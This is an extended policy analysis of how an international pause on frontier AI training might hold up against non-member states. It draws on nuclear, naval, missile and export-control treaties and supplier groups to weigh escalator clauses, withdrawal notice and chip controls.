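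Some reports give the gap between the best American and Chinese models as a percentage, which makes it look negligible. Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7 per cent, according to Caixin Global (2026), and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave around 3 per cent in October. Readers can't convert a difference in scores into catch-up time unless they also know how quickly the scores are rising.

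A lag can also shorten in months while the gap in capability stays the same, if the frontier speeds up, as it seems to have done. After September 2024, the frontier on Epoch AI's index rose by 14 points a year, so a gap of eight points would have equalled about seven months. Since January 2026, open-weight models have trailed closed ones by eight points, which Epoch AI equates with only four months. This comparison is between types of model rather than countries, though the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

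Developers release models at irregular intervals, so the estimated lag also depends on the comparison used. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that it changes depending on whether one compares a Chinese model with the American model just above it, the one just below it, or a line fitted through them all.

But the largest problem is that all of these measurements describe the gap while both sides are racing. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, point out that the relevant gap for a slowdown is the one that would exist if the United States slowed down. They separate China's homegrown capabilities from those it derives from the United States, which is similar to Gan's distinction between own research and diffusion. The share of Chinese progress that comes from each source matters more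 than whether the lag is six months or eight, and it is much harder to observe.

The limited evidence points in two directions. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Companies with so little compute would struggle to stay within months of the frontier unless they were learning a lot from the leaders, so it is plausible that diffusion accounts for a large share of their progress.

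On the other hand, Gan's calibrated follower does as much research of its own as a country with 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute, and China has more than that. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the US has about nine times as much compute as China. Under Gan's square-root rule, a ninth of the compute gives a third of the research speed, and Gan's results for followers of that kind imply a catch-up time of eight or nine months. Cooperation would then stop being supportable somewhere between month 2.5 and month 8. Chinese researchers may get less out of each chip, but 12 months looks like the optimistic end of the range.

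Scher and colleagues are more pessimistic and expect an American pause to gain six months. That is roughly the length of the American lead, and it doesn't allow for a follower slowing down when it has less to copy. Given this estimate and Gan's, six to 12 months is a reasonable range for the time a unilateral halt would gain.

Scher and colleagues expect a pause by both the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, to last until the next closest developer catches up, likely in a couple of years. A third country would have fewer chips, and it would have less to learn from the paused leaders as it approached their level. Even after catching up, it might not be close to superintelligence, and they say it is unclear how long getting there would take.

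### What each lever changes

Supplier controls lengthen catch-up time by slowing the refuser's own research. In Gan's calibration, cutting the follower's research speed by a quarter adds 1.5 months to the 12-month catch-up time, and halving the growth of its research capacity adds 1.3 months. Halving diffusion adds more, 2.9 months, because the follower depends heavily on it. If China relies less on diffusion than Gan assumes, chips matter more and secrecy matters less.

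Anthropic has claimed much larger gains. In May it argued that closing the loopholes in chip controls and stopping distillation could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, compared with a lead it estimated at "several months" at the time. Its figures aren't directly comparable with Gan's, which are for modest restrictions on a follower once the leader has halted, while Anthropic was describing a lead that the United States would build before 2028 by continuing at full speed. Parrack adds that espionage could wipe out much of any lead overnight, a danger that Gan's assumption of steady monthly diffusion leaves out.

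Chip supply also affects how quickly the window shrinks during a long pause. If compute doubled every three months instead of every six, the window in Gan's main example would last only until month 10.9. A treaty that stopped training but let members keep adding chips to their data centres would become harder to enforce every month. Both the MIRI draft and Plan A try to prevent this by keeping new chips in inspected sites, where a covert programme could not easily use them.

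Inspection shortens the time it takes to detect violations. By Gan's figures, monitors would need to uncover them about twice as quickly by month 24 as at the start to keep deterring a secret programme. Halving the cost of monitoring prolongs the agreement more than any other change in the table.

Preparation shortens the time to decide and act. In the main example, a one-month delay in restarting brings the last supportable date forward by about four months, and a second month brings it forward by about four more. A coalition would avoid weeks of argument between governments if it had agreed in advance what counts as a violation, who may declare one and what follows.

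The only response in Gan's game, though, is to restart training, which protects the leader from being overtaken but ends the pause. To keep the pause, members have to slow or stop the refuser, and that will usually take longer than resuming their own training runs. Sanctions, for example, help only if they take effect before the refuser finishes its programme.

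## Arms treaties that ran with major states missing

China and France already had nuclear weapons when the NPT entered into force in 1970, but both stayed out until 1992. The treaty needed only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and any 40 other states to ratify it, so their absence didn't delay it.

### How well the nuclear treaty restrained its members

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy said that a US president in the 1970s might face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 nations had nuclear weapons. Four had them at the time, and nine do today. Kennedy was describing a danger, not making a firm forecast, and the NPT is not the only reason it was averted. American protection gave West Germany and Japan less reason to want a bomb, and many other countries never wanted one. South Africa built six bombs, then dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991.

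Still, the members' record is good. Only North Korea has withdrawn, and no country has built nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

It is harder to show that the treaty caused this restraint, because governments choose whether to sign. Some members would never have built a bomb anyway, and a government that wants one has good reason to hide that. Of 13 earlier statistical studies, six found less proliferation among members, while seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

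CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains how the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to get round this problem in 2016. They treated each country in each year as a separate case, estimated how likely it was to ratify the treaty, and paired members with non-members that looked very similar on this and other measures. The estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 per cent for non-members and 1.14 per cent for members, or about a sixth as high.

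Matching only corrects for differences that researchers can measure, and they can't measure a government's private wish for a bomb. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that unmeasured differences would have to be quite large to reverse their result. CSIS considers their result the most credible statistical answer so far, but doubts that statistics can settle the question.

Even if the effect is real, it applies only to members, and the treaty did not stop India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined, from acquiring nuclear weapons. The NPT could survive that because a ninth nuclear-armed state makes the world more dangerous without making everyone else's restraint pointless. If MIRI is right that one superintelligence project could kill everyone, an AI treaty with the NPT's record would be a disaster. The record is more encouraging for a slowdown meant to gain a few years, since it suggests that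 most members will keep their word for decades while a few states stay outside.

### Naval limits that loosened when an outsider built

Between the world wars, the naval powers agreed to let treaty members exceed their limits if an outsider's shipbuilding threatened them, a provision the NPT lacks. The 1922 Washington treaty fixed the battleship strength of the United States, Britain and Japan at a ratio of 5:5:3. In London in 1930, the three countries also agreed to limit their cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but France and Italy did not accept those limits.

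The negotiators covered this gap in Article 21 of the 1930 agreement, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, with what became known as an escalator clause. If a member judged that an outsider's new ships materially affected its security, it could announce how much extra tonnage it needed and build it. The other members could then make a proportionate increase in the same category of ship.

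Britain invoked the clause in July 1936 to keep extra destroyers because of Hitler's new navy, according to Time magazine. This allowed Japan to keep more destroyers too, but Japan wanted to take part of its allowance as submarines. When the United States objected, Japan invoked the clause itself to keep 15,000 tons of old submarines, according to a wire report in Papers Past's *Naval Freedom*. A statement in the US State Department archive accepts that Japan was the "sole judge" of its own needs. German shipbuilding had thus led to a larger Japanese submarine fleet.

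Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would end the Washington treaty, and it left the next London conference in January 1936 after the other powers refused it parity. Davis (1936), in *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*, told the US Senate that the remaining powers had to decide whether to give up or negotiate whatever treaty was still possible. Only Britain and the United States were willing to extend the limits on total tonnage, so the new treaty mainly restricted the size of ships and their guns.

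The 1936 text, in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, contains two provisions for a Japanese refusal. One automatically raised the limit on battleship guns from 14 inches to 16 if any signatory of the Washington Naval Treaty had not accepted the lower figure by April 1937. A telegram in the US State Department archive shows that the other major naval powers had agreed to 14 inches. Japan did not agree, so the limit rose.

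The second provision, Article 25, applied if a non-party authorised, built or acquired a ship above the limits. A member that wanted to respond had to tell the others exactly what it planned. The members would then consult to keep any departures from the limits small. After three months, each member could exceed the limits as far as it thought its security required.

In February 1938 Britain, France and the United States asked Japan about its battleship plans. The foreign secretary told Parliament that Japan had refused to give any information or assurances, or to discuss future limits (Hansard, 1938). Japan argued in its reply that sharing information would not contribute to fair disarmament without a limit on the number of ships (quoted in ibiblio).

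The three governments suspected Japan of building oversized battleships but couldn't prove it. US secretary of state Cordell Hull (1938) privately admitted that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of a ship that would trigger Article 25. Within days, though, he proposed telling the other members that Japan's silence left them no alternative but to accept the reports. He also wanted no new upper limit, and warned that the United States might act alone if the talks dragged on.

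On 30 June the members agreed to raise the ceiling from 35,000 tons to 45,000. Britain had wanted a lower figure and promised not to exceed 40,000 tons for the time being, according to Hansard (1938). Germany signed a similar protocol with Britain the same day, and UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938) shows that Italy acceded in December.

The suspicions were correct. Japan had begun building the battleship *Yamato* in November 1937, three months before it refused to answer. History of War's *Iowa class battleships* notes that rumours put the new Japanese ships at 46,000 tons, when they were about 62,000. The members had based their new ceiling on a serious underestimate.

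Papers Past's *Navy Strength* reports that Japanese naval officials told the press the American decision would compel Japan to build bigger ships. Japan was already building one, so the escalator clause did not start that race, though it did give Japan a convenient public excuse. The clause probably kept the treaty alive for another 14 months, until war broke out in Europe, and Italy joined the treaty after the limit had gone up.

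Some of the promised restraint never happened. Germany, which had a separate naval pact with Britain, told Britain that its battleship *Bismarck* would displace 35,000 tons, but the finished ship came to about 41,000. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968) was therefore too generous in concluding that signatories appeared to have honoured the naval treaties, including that pact.

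### A test ban that 44 states must ratify

The negotiators of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty took the opposite approach and required 44 named states, all of which had nuclear reactors and had taken part in the talks, to ratify the treaty before it could take effect. It opened for signature in September 1996 and was still not in force in April 2026, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026).

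Nine of the 44 ratifications are missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed, while the United States, China, Israel, Iran and Egypt have signed but not ratified. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023. It cited the United States' failure to ratify, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. A joint statement published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan urges all nine states to ratify. The treaty's organisation, the CTBTO (2026), describes entry into force as a central priority of its work in 2025.

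Even so, nuclear testing has almost ended. Governments carried out more than 2,000 tests between 1945 and 1996, but since 1998 only North Korea has openly conducted any. The treaty is not the only reason, because the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States had stopped before it opened for signature. They had also learned a great deal from earlier tests, so they gave up fairly little by stopping. Frontier AI developers would give up much more, so informal compliance with an AI treaty in the same position would be less likely.

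The CTBTO's preparatory commission has built a worldwide system for detecting explosions, but it cannot carry out on-site inspections until the treaty is in force. The Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* reports that US officials have accused China of a secret test in 2020, and that Trump has threatened to resume American testing "on an equal basis". International inspectors have no right to visit the site to check the accusation.

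### Two treaties without a middle option

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles under it. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and Russia denied it. The United States gave six months' notice in February 2019 that it would withdraw, and left that August.

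The State Department said the United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty because Russia had violated it, and held Moscow solely responsible for the treaty's end. But China, which had never been a party, was also part of the argument for leaving. In 2017 the head of US Pacific Command told Congress that about 95 per cent of China's missile force would breach the treaty if China belonged to it. When Trump announced the plan to withdraw in October 2018, he complained that Russia and China could both build missiles that the United States could not. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the US military tested a missile that the treaty had banned.

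The 1997 convention banning anti-personnel landmines lost members for a different reason. Russia had never joined, and most of Russia's neighbours accepted that for more than two decades. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving because military threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had significantly increased. Those four countries and Finland gave formal notice of withdrawal that summer. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in.

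The landmine convention allows no reservations, so a member that felt threatened could only comply fully or leave. The INF Treaty had no escalator clause either. The five European states that left the landmine convention might have stayed if it had let them stockpile mines for their borders with Russia and Belarus without laying them.

Both cases suggest that members can tolerate an outsider for a long time and then change their minds when it starts to look dangerous. In a pause, that would probably happen as the refuser approached the frozen level of capability, when members would have the least time to respond.

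### Who must join before the limits apply

A pause treaty modelled on the test ban would give dozens of governments a veto. Negotiators sometimes avoid this by requiring ratification from states that account for a set share of the regulated activity, instead of naming the states. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases needed 55 ratifications, including industrialised countries responsible for 55 per cent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. But after the United States refused to ratify, the protocol could not take effect without Russia, which delayed it until 2005.

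The same method would work even less well with compute. Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times as much compute as China, which would give it 90 per cent of their combined total. The United States could then meet any threshold up to 90 per cent of that total without China, while China alone could only just meet a threshold of 10 per cent.

Naming both countries makes more sense. Scher and colleagues treat them as indispensable, and so does the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit whose proposed treaty would let AI safety institutes pause development if they judged the risks unacceptable. Either country could then block the treaty from taking effect, but a treaty missing either one would be seriously incomplete anyway.

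Adding more names would give other governments a chance to hold up the agreement and would reopen the question of Taiwan's status. The chip-making countries could instead join when they were ready, while coordinating their export rules with the founders. If the United States or China delayed ratification, the others could still build inspection teams and chip registers, much as the CTBTO built its monitoring system.

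### How much notice a leaver should give

Past treaties differ widely on withdrawal:

| Agreement or proposal | Notice required | Who has used it |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Two years | Japan, 1934 |
| NPT | Three months | North Korea, 2003 |
| INF Treaty | Six months | United States, 2019 |
| Landmine convention | Six months, or until the end of any armed conflict the leaver is in | Five European states, 2025 |
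| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Twelve months, with a similar wartime rule | Nobody |
| MIRI draft | Twelve months | – |
| Finke | Four months | – |

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a July survey of earlier treaties and how they end, chose a four-month notice period by imagining an emergency. In it, NATO and China have agreed to limit training compute, and a non-party that was far behind obtains enough chips to train at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to complete, so members that gave notice when construction began would be free to respond as it finished. Four months is within the normal range but on the short side, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements.

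This calculation assumes that members notice the construction immediately. If they took three months to find it and decide what to do, they would still be under the limit three months after the data centre opened. But the refuser would then have to train its model, which could take several more months. Finke also acknowledges that construction could get faster.

MIRI is concerned about states that leave, so its draft agreement requires 12 months' notice. During that time, the departing state would help the others certify that it could not build dangerous AI afterwards. In practice, it would have to give up its large clusters or let the others disable them. A state that wanted to leave in order to race is unlikely to agree to that, so the provision depends on the threat of sanctions or force.

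A long notice period doesn't stop preparations either. Japan was designing the *Yamato* while the Washington treaty still applied, and began building it less than a year after the treaty expired. An AI developer could likewise use the notice period to collect data and test algorithms on small models, then start a large training run the day its government was no longer bound by the treaty.

The two proposals conflict because one exit clause has to serve two purposes. A member threatened by an outsider needs to act quickly, but the other members need plenty of warning if one of them wants to leave altogether. A twelve-month notice period would last as long as the entire catch-up in Gan's main example. A weaker third country would probably take longer to catch up, but the notice period could still be too long for a member that wanted to match it.

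The 1936 naval treaty let members respond to an outsider without leaving the treaty. A member could exceed particular limits three months after reporting an outsider's oversized ship, but the treaty had no general exit clause and was due to last until the end of 1942. An AI agreement could also separate responding from leaving, with a short wait before a limited response and a much longer one before exit.

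Finke would omit the exit clause if no non-party had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. Even then, a state might be able to leave. The Vienna Convention sometimes allows this after an unforeseen and fundamental change of circumstances, and Finke thinks a non-party's sudden progress might qualify.

Finke also recommends that the first agreement expire after five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the compute limit. If the members couldn't agree on them, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. An expiry date is easy to verify, but companies that expected the limits to lapse would spend the final months preparing for a rush.

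### Whether an escalator clause would protect a pause

In a pause, an escalator clause would let members raise their ceiling if a refuser was about to pass it. Members could respond together while keeping the inspectors and other limits in place. The refuser would also know that it couldn't gain a lead simply by passing the ceiling.

Matching a refuser's progress helps against the danger that it will gain military superiority, in the same way as building a bigger battleship. But if the danger is that developers will lose control of a powerful system, letting more of them build one makes things worse. An escalator clause would therefore suit Amodei's plan, which aims to keep the democracies ahead, much better than the MIRI draft, under which the coalition would try to stop the refuser.

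Raising the ceiling could also speed up the refuser, because members that resumed progress would give it more to copy. Members could limit this copying by keeping their new work secret, but secrecy would make it harder for them to check on one another.

Members can also loosen a limit too easily. In 1938 the naval treaty's members did so on the basis of rumours and a refusal to answer questions. A government under pressure from its own AI companies could do the same after a report of a hidden data centre. The United States and China could then both train larger models because of a third country's programme, and each would have to worry about how far the other intended to go.

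Better drafting could reduce that risk. The automatic rule on gun size is a better model than Article 25, because the negotiators fixed both the trigger and the size of the increase in advance. An AI treaty could allow the ceiling to rise once, by a set amount, and only after a joint technical panel found that a refuser was close to the frozen level. A prohibited training run by a state that was still far behind would not trigger the increase. The treaty could also restore the old ceiling if the refuser stopped.

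The naval timetable, however, would be too slow for an AI pause. The *Yamato* took just over four years to build, so members had time for three months of consultation. Three months would use up a quarter of a 12-month catch-up time and half of a six-month one.

An escalator clause also deters a refuser only if the members could resume building. Before Japan left the 1936 conference, the US fleet was below its treaty limits and the American public opposed rearmament. The study for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency argues that this left Washington unable to threaten Japan with a renewed naval race. A coalition that had dispersed its researchers and dismantled its data centres during a long pause would have the same problem.

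## Supplier groups that withheld nuclear, missile and military technology

An escalator clause lets a coalition speed up when a refuser gets close. The coalition can also try to slow the refuser down by withholding technology the refuser needs. Governments have done this since the late 1940s through supplier groups, whose members make a critical technology and agree not to sell it to certain buyers. A supplier group doesn't need its target's consent, so it can act against a state that never signed a treaty.

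### How a supplier group works

Members of a supplier group agree on a control list that describes the restricted goods in technical detail, and each government makes its companies apply for a licence before exporting anything on it. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) has worked roughly this way since the 1970s and now has 48 member governments. According to its own account in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), the group has no formal secretariat, its guidelines aren't legally binding, and it changes them only by consensus. Each government decides for itself whether to license a sale.

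Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group are tempted to sell because a company that turns down an order loses the money, and the buyer still gets the technology if a competitor fills the order. Members therefore tell one another when they refuse to license a dual-use item (one with both civilian and military uses), and the others consult the member that refused before they approve such a sale. Since 2004 the guidelines have also included a "catch-all" rule for stopping goods that are not on the group's control lists but may be meant for a nuclear weapons programme.

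Competition between sellers affects the conditions of a sale as well as the price. Gheorghe (2019) argues in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* that sellers who fear losing a contract relax their restrictions on how the buyer may use the technology. A seller known for insisting on inspections loses business to one with looser requirements. The more suppliers there are, the more easily a buyer can play them off against each other.

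### India and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

India was very good at playing suppliers against one another. In July 1955 Homi Bhabha, who ran its nuclear programme, accepted an invitation to Moscow while the United States was trying to arrange a research reactor near Bombay. Indian officials then told the Americans about the benefits Moscow could provide. Gheorghe shows that India used similar tactics on Britain, Canada and France, even though the three were allies. India got better equipment on better terms, and it refused to place its imported facilities under international inspection. In 1974 it tested a nuclear device with plutonium made using a Canadian reactor and American reprocessing technology.

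The following year seven supplier countries, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London. They agreed to hold back plants that enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, the two ways to make bomb material, and to require inspections of what they did sell.

South Korea was one of the first buyers to meet this resistance. It wanted a reprocessing plant from France and reactors from Canada, and US intelligence thought it could have a bomb within ten years. The US persuaded France to withdraw its offer in return for compensation, while Canada threatened to withhold the reactors. South Korea began to back down in January 1976 and had given up by 1981. The supplier group was not solely responsible, because South Korea also depended on American protection and the US threatened to stop funding the reactors it had already sold there.

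The NSG did very little from 1978 to 1991. It revived after the Gulf War, when the world learned that Iraq, a member of the NPT, had bought dual-use equipment that the group's list didn't cover and used it to make items that the list did cover. In 1992 the members added a dual-use list. They also agreed to sell nuclear equipment to a state outside the five recognised nuclear powers only if it accepted inspections at all of its nuclear facilities, including those it had built itself. India refused, so it could no longer sign new contracts for reactors or fuel with NSG members.

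The withholding of nuclear technology had hurt India's electricity supply long before 1992. Canada ended its help after India's 1974 nuclear test, leaving a power reactor in Rajasthan unfinished. Indian engineers completed it in 1981. India built more reactors of the same type, but in 2008 nuclear power still supplied less than 3 per cent of its electricity. The reactors were running at roughly half their capacity because Indian mines could not produce enough uranium.

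India's weapons programme suffered much less than its power stations, because bombs need far less uranium. India tested again in 1998 and built an arsenal. A refuser that was short of AI chips could likewise put most of them into one training run and leave few for its commercial AI services.

In 2005 the United States decided to seek civilian nuclear trade with India, partly to gain a partner against China. The NSG granted India an exemption in September 2008. According to the IAEA document, India had agreed to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones, admit inspectors to the civilian ones, tighten its export controls and continue its moratorium on testing. In return it could import nuclear fuel and technology for the inspected facilities. It kept its weapons and stayed outside the NPT.

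India held out for 34 years after its first test, and the group changed its rules even though India had kept its bomb. American, French and Russian companies all hoped to sell it reactors. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that members have still refused India's and Pakistan's applications to join the NSG, on the grounds that neither belongs to the NPT. But a large refuser could reasonably expect its market and its friendship to become more valuable to suppliers over time. A supplier group can more safely plan to withhold technology from such a state for a few years than for a few decades.

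### CoCom and the Soviet bloc

The Soviet Union was a partner in the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) but the target of CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. Between 1949 and 1994 the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan used CoCom to keep military and dual-use technology from the Soviet bloc. Members had to agree unanimously, so any member could veto another's request to sell a listed item.

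The veto was weaker in practice. As relations with Moscow improved in the 1970s, the number of exceptions rose into the thousands each year. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025, *Texas National Security Review*), the most thorough recent assessment, describes how the United States asked for more exceptions and others followed its example. In one case the Nixon administration let an American company sell the Soviets machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped them improve the guidance of their missiles.

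A veto also can't stop a sale that nobody submits for approval. In the 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned firm, broke CoCom's rules by selling the Soviets advanced computer-controlled milling machines. A Leningrad shipyard used them to make quieter propellers, and NATO found it harder to track Soviet submarines. Toshiba had turned down earlier Soviet requests but changed its mind when it learned that French firms were selling similar equipment. The French government excused those sales by saying, among other things, that the machines were only "slightly above" the limit and that CoCom didn't work very well anyway.

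Nobody knows exactly how far CoCom held the Soviet Union back. Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Pentagon's export controls, estimated in 1978 that they had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. The Pentagon later calculated that Soviet acquisition of Western technology had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s to 4 to 6 years in the mid-1980s. These figures are hard to reconcile, even allowing for the different fields, and both come from people whose job was to defend or tighten the controls. Philip Hanson, an economist who studied Soviet imports of Western technology, concluded only that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint.

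The embargo's effects are also hard to separate from those of Soviet industry's own failings. By the early 1980s about a thousand KGB agents were stealing foreign technology. They got a great deal of it, but Soviet factories often couldn't use it well. The managers of one chemical plant made British exporters rewrite an instruction to open a valve to specify both hands and three turns. By the time Soviet engineers had copied a Western factory, the original was out of date.

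Lind and Mastanduno draw three lessons for the current American controls on China. The first is that lists of controlled technologies grow. CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s with a narrow list, but almost any advanced technology can help an army, and American politicians kept adding items to punish Soviet behaviour or to avoid looking soft. By the 1980s the Pentagon was trying to restrict personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. A longer list is harder to enforce and gives companies in member states more reasons to cheat.

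Their second lesson is that targets evade the controls, and China is much better than the Soviet Union was at using what it gets. The third is that controls cause quarrels among allies. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the United States applied its sanctions to European companies working on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to ignore the sanctions and fulfil their contracts. Trade with the Soviet bloc was at most a tenth of CoCom members' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

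This is a strong case against expecting export controls to hold China back for decades, but a weaker one against using them to support a pause that needs only a few extra years. Lind and Mastanduno think controls on chokepoints work best in the short term. Allies might also find it easier to withhold technology to support an agreed safety limit than to help preserve an American lead, though China could still retaliate against them.

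Lind and Mastanduno advise against creating a new CoCom because some allies would refuse to choose a side. But by their own account, CoCom's decisions applied to all its members at once, while the United States now negotiates with one government at a time. Chinese companies have used the gaps between American and allied announcements to stockpile chips and chipmaking machines. A coalition could avoid these gaps by agreeing on its control list in private and putting it into effect everywhere on the same day.

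### A missile project that stopped and two that continued

The G7 countries founded the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987 as an informal association not based on a treaty. They agreed to restrict exports of rockets able to carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, along with the parts and know-how to build them. *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Ozga, 1994) traces the MTCR to American alarm over events such as South Korea's missile test in 1978 and Iraq's attempt a year later to buy old rocket stages from Italy.

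The best-known success of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is the end of Condor II, a ballistic missile project shared by Argentina, Egypt and Iraq. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Argentina was to develop the missile, Iraq to pay for it and Egypt to procure the technology. Argentina could not build the missile alone. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear security, reports that a Swiss-based consortium called Consen directed the project and that the German firm MBB provided most of the expertise. Many of the essential suppliers were therefore in MTCR countries.

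President Carlos Menem cancelled the Consen contract in August 1990 and had officially ended the Condor II programme by that November, according to a CIA report cited by FAS. He was also fighting the Argentine air force for control of the programme. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that the missile never flew. Besides the MTCR, NTI gives two reasons for the programme's end: the funding arrangement collapsed, and the United States offered computer and nuclear technology in exchange for ending it. Denial made Condor II slower and more expensive, and the American offers gave Menem a reason to stop paying for it.

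North Korea, which did not belong to the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), sold Pakistan and Iran the technology of its Nodong missile. Pakistan tested its version, the Ghauri, in April 1998, and Iran tested its own, the Shahab-3, three months later. The MTCR's members could stop their own companies from helping, but they could not stop North Korea, which was poor, isolated and in need of money.

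### Whether denial stops a programme or delays it

Gheorghe counts seven countries that acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, before the NSG existed, or about one every four years. Two more acquired them in the NSG's early period, between 1975 and 1990, or one every eight years, and one did in the 24 years from 1991 to 2014. This pattern fits the theory that suppliers' cooperation slows the spread of weapons. But the NPT took effect only five years before the NSG began, and Gheorghe accepts that the treaty and its inspectors helped, so the dates alone can't show how much the NSG contributed.

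Gheorghe attributes the change to the superpowers beginning to cooperate. In the 1950s they had competed instead. The Watson Institute's *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019) summarises research on how the United States and the Soviet Union abandoned secrecy and shared nuclear technology with allies such as France and China. Two AI rivals could be drawn into the same contest, each supplying compute to its allies for fear that the other would do it first.

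Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that widespread restraint was possible only because the superpowers colluded to coerce some states. This was feasible because most other states complied voluntarily in exchange for civilian nuclear technology. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the arrangement substantially reduced proliferation. If they are right, a coalition needs agreement among its strongest members and an offer good enough that only a few states have to be coerced.

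The main challenge to this comes from research on gas centrifuges, which most recent nuclear programmes have used to enrich uranium. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, examined the history of centrifuges in twenty countries and concluded that nearly all states could now build a basic one without foreign help or controlled materials. In an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp said the technological barrier had disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. The design had hardly changed since the 1960s, while ordinary industry had kept improving.

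Other researchers still think foreign supplies matter. Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* finds that states that receive sensitive nuclear assistance are more likely to build weapons, although states that want weapons are also more likely to seek it. The presentation *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* points out that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges on their own and turned to foreign suppliers. Both sides may be right, since many countries that could easily build centrifuges, such as Sweden and Italy, decided not to build a bomb.

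Getting technology from abroad doesn't always save time. Pakistan's centrifuge, based on stolen European plans, took six years to complete, compared with an average of two years for simple designs that countries developed themselves. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, cites these estimates from Kemp and explains that blueprints leave out the practical knowledge of the people who drew them. A state or other actor that refused to join an AI pause might have similar trouble if it obtained chips but lacked experienced engineers, though it could hire them.

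Kemp's argument implies that supplier controls would gain less time from each further year of a pause, unless the coalition also found a way to slow the refuser's research. The Soviet Union kept falling behind partly because the technology it was copying kept improving. Under a pause, the level that a refuser must reach would stay fixed, while better algorithms would reduce the compute needed to reach it. The refuser's task would become more like building a 1960s centrifuge, which gets easier every decade.

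### What the cases have in common

| Case | Where the buyer could turn instead | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea's reprocessing plant | No willing supplier | Abandoned by 1981 |
| India after 1974 | Its own industry and mines | Built weapons, but produced little nuclear power |
| Soviet bloc under CoCom | Theft, smuggling and member states that broke the rules | Lagged in technology but remained a military rival |
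| Condor II | Nobody who could replace the European firms | Cancelled in 1990 |
| Pakistani and Iranian missiles | North Korea | Both tested in 1998 |

Withholding technology worked best when few countries could supply it and all of them held back. It failed if even one supplier outside the group was willing to sell. Fewer countries can supply advanced chips than could supply missiles in the 1990s, because very few companies can make them.

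Including a rival in a supplier group helps only if the rival shares the group's aim. The Soviet Union did not want more states to have nuclear weapons, and it remained a reliable partner in the Nuclear Suppliers Group throughout the late Cold War. Russia also belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, the much looser successor to CoCom, but according to Lind and Mastanduno it has obstructed updates to the control lists as its relations with the West have worsened. China would likewise strengthen an AI supplier group if it wanted the pause to succeed, but if it did not, it could block decisions in a group that worked by consensus.

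Export controls are easier to enforce when they cover fewer goods. The MIRI draft's restrictions on non-parties would be hard to enforce because they extend to the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. A list limited to AI chips, their memory and the machines that make them would leave open some ways of getting computing power, but governments would be more likely to keep enforcing it.

### Whether denial speeds up self-reliance

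Critics of export controls argue that a state cut off from foreign technology will learn to make its own, and then no one will have any leverage over it. This has happened with nuclear weapons. The United States ended nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946, and Britain tested its own bomb in 1952. The Soviet Union decided in June 1959 not to give China a prototype bomb. China named its bomb project 596, after the year and month of that refusal, and tested a weapon in 1964.

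Controls can also push foreign companies to stop using the supplier's parts. American satellite firms' share of the world market fell from 63 per cent in 1998 to 41 per cent in 2005, and Lind and Mastanduno attribute the fall to strict American export rules. They suspect current controls are speeding up Chinese innovation in the same way.

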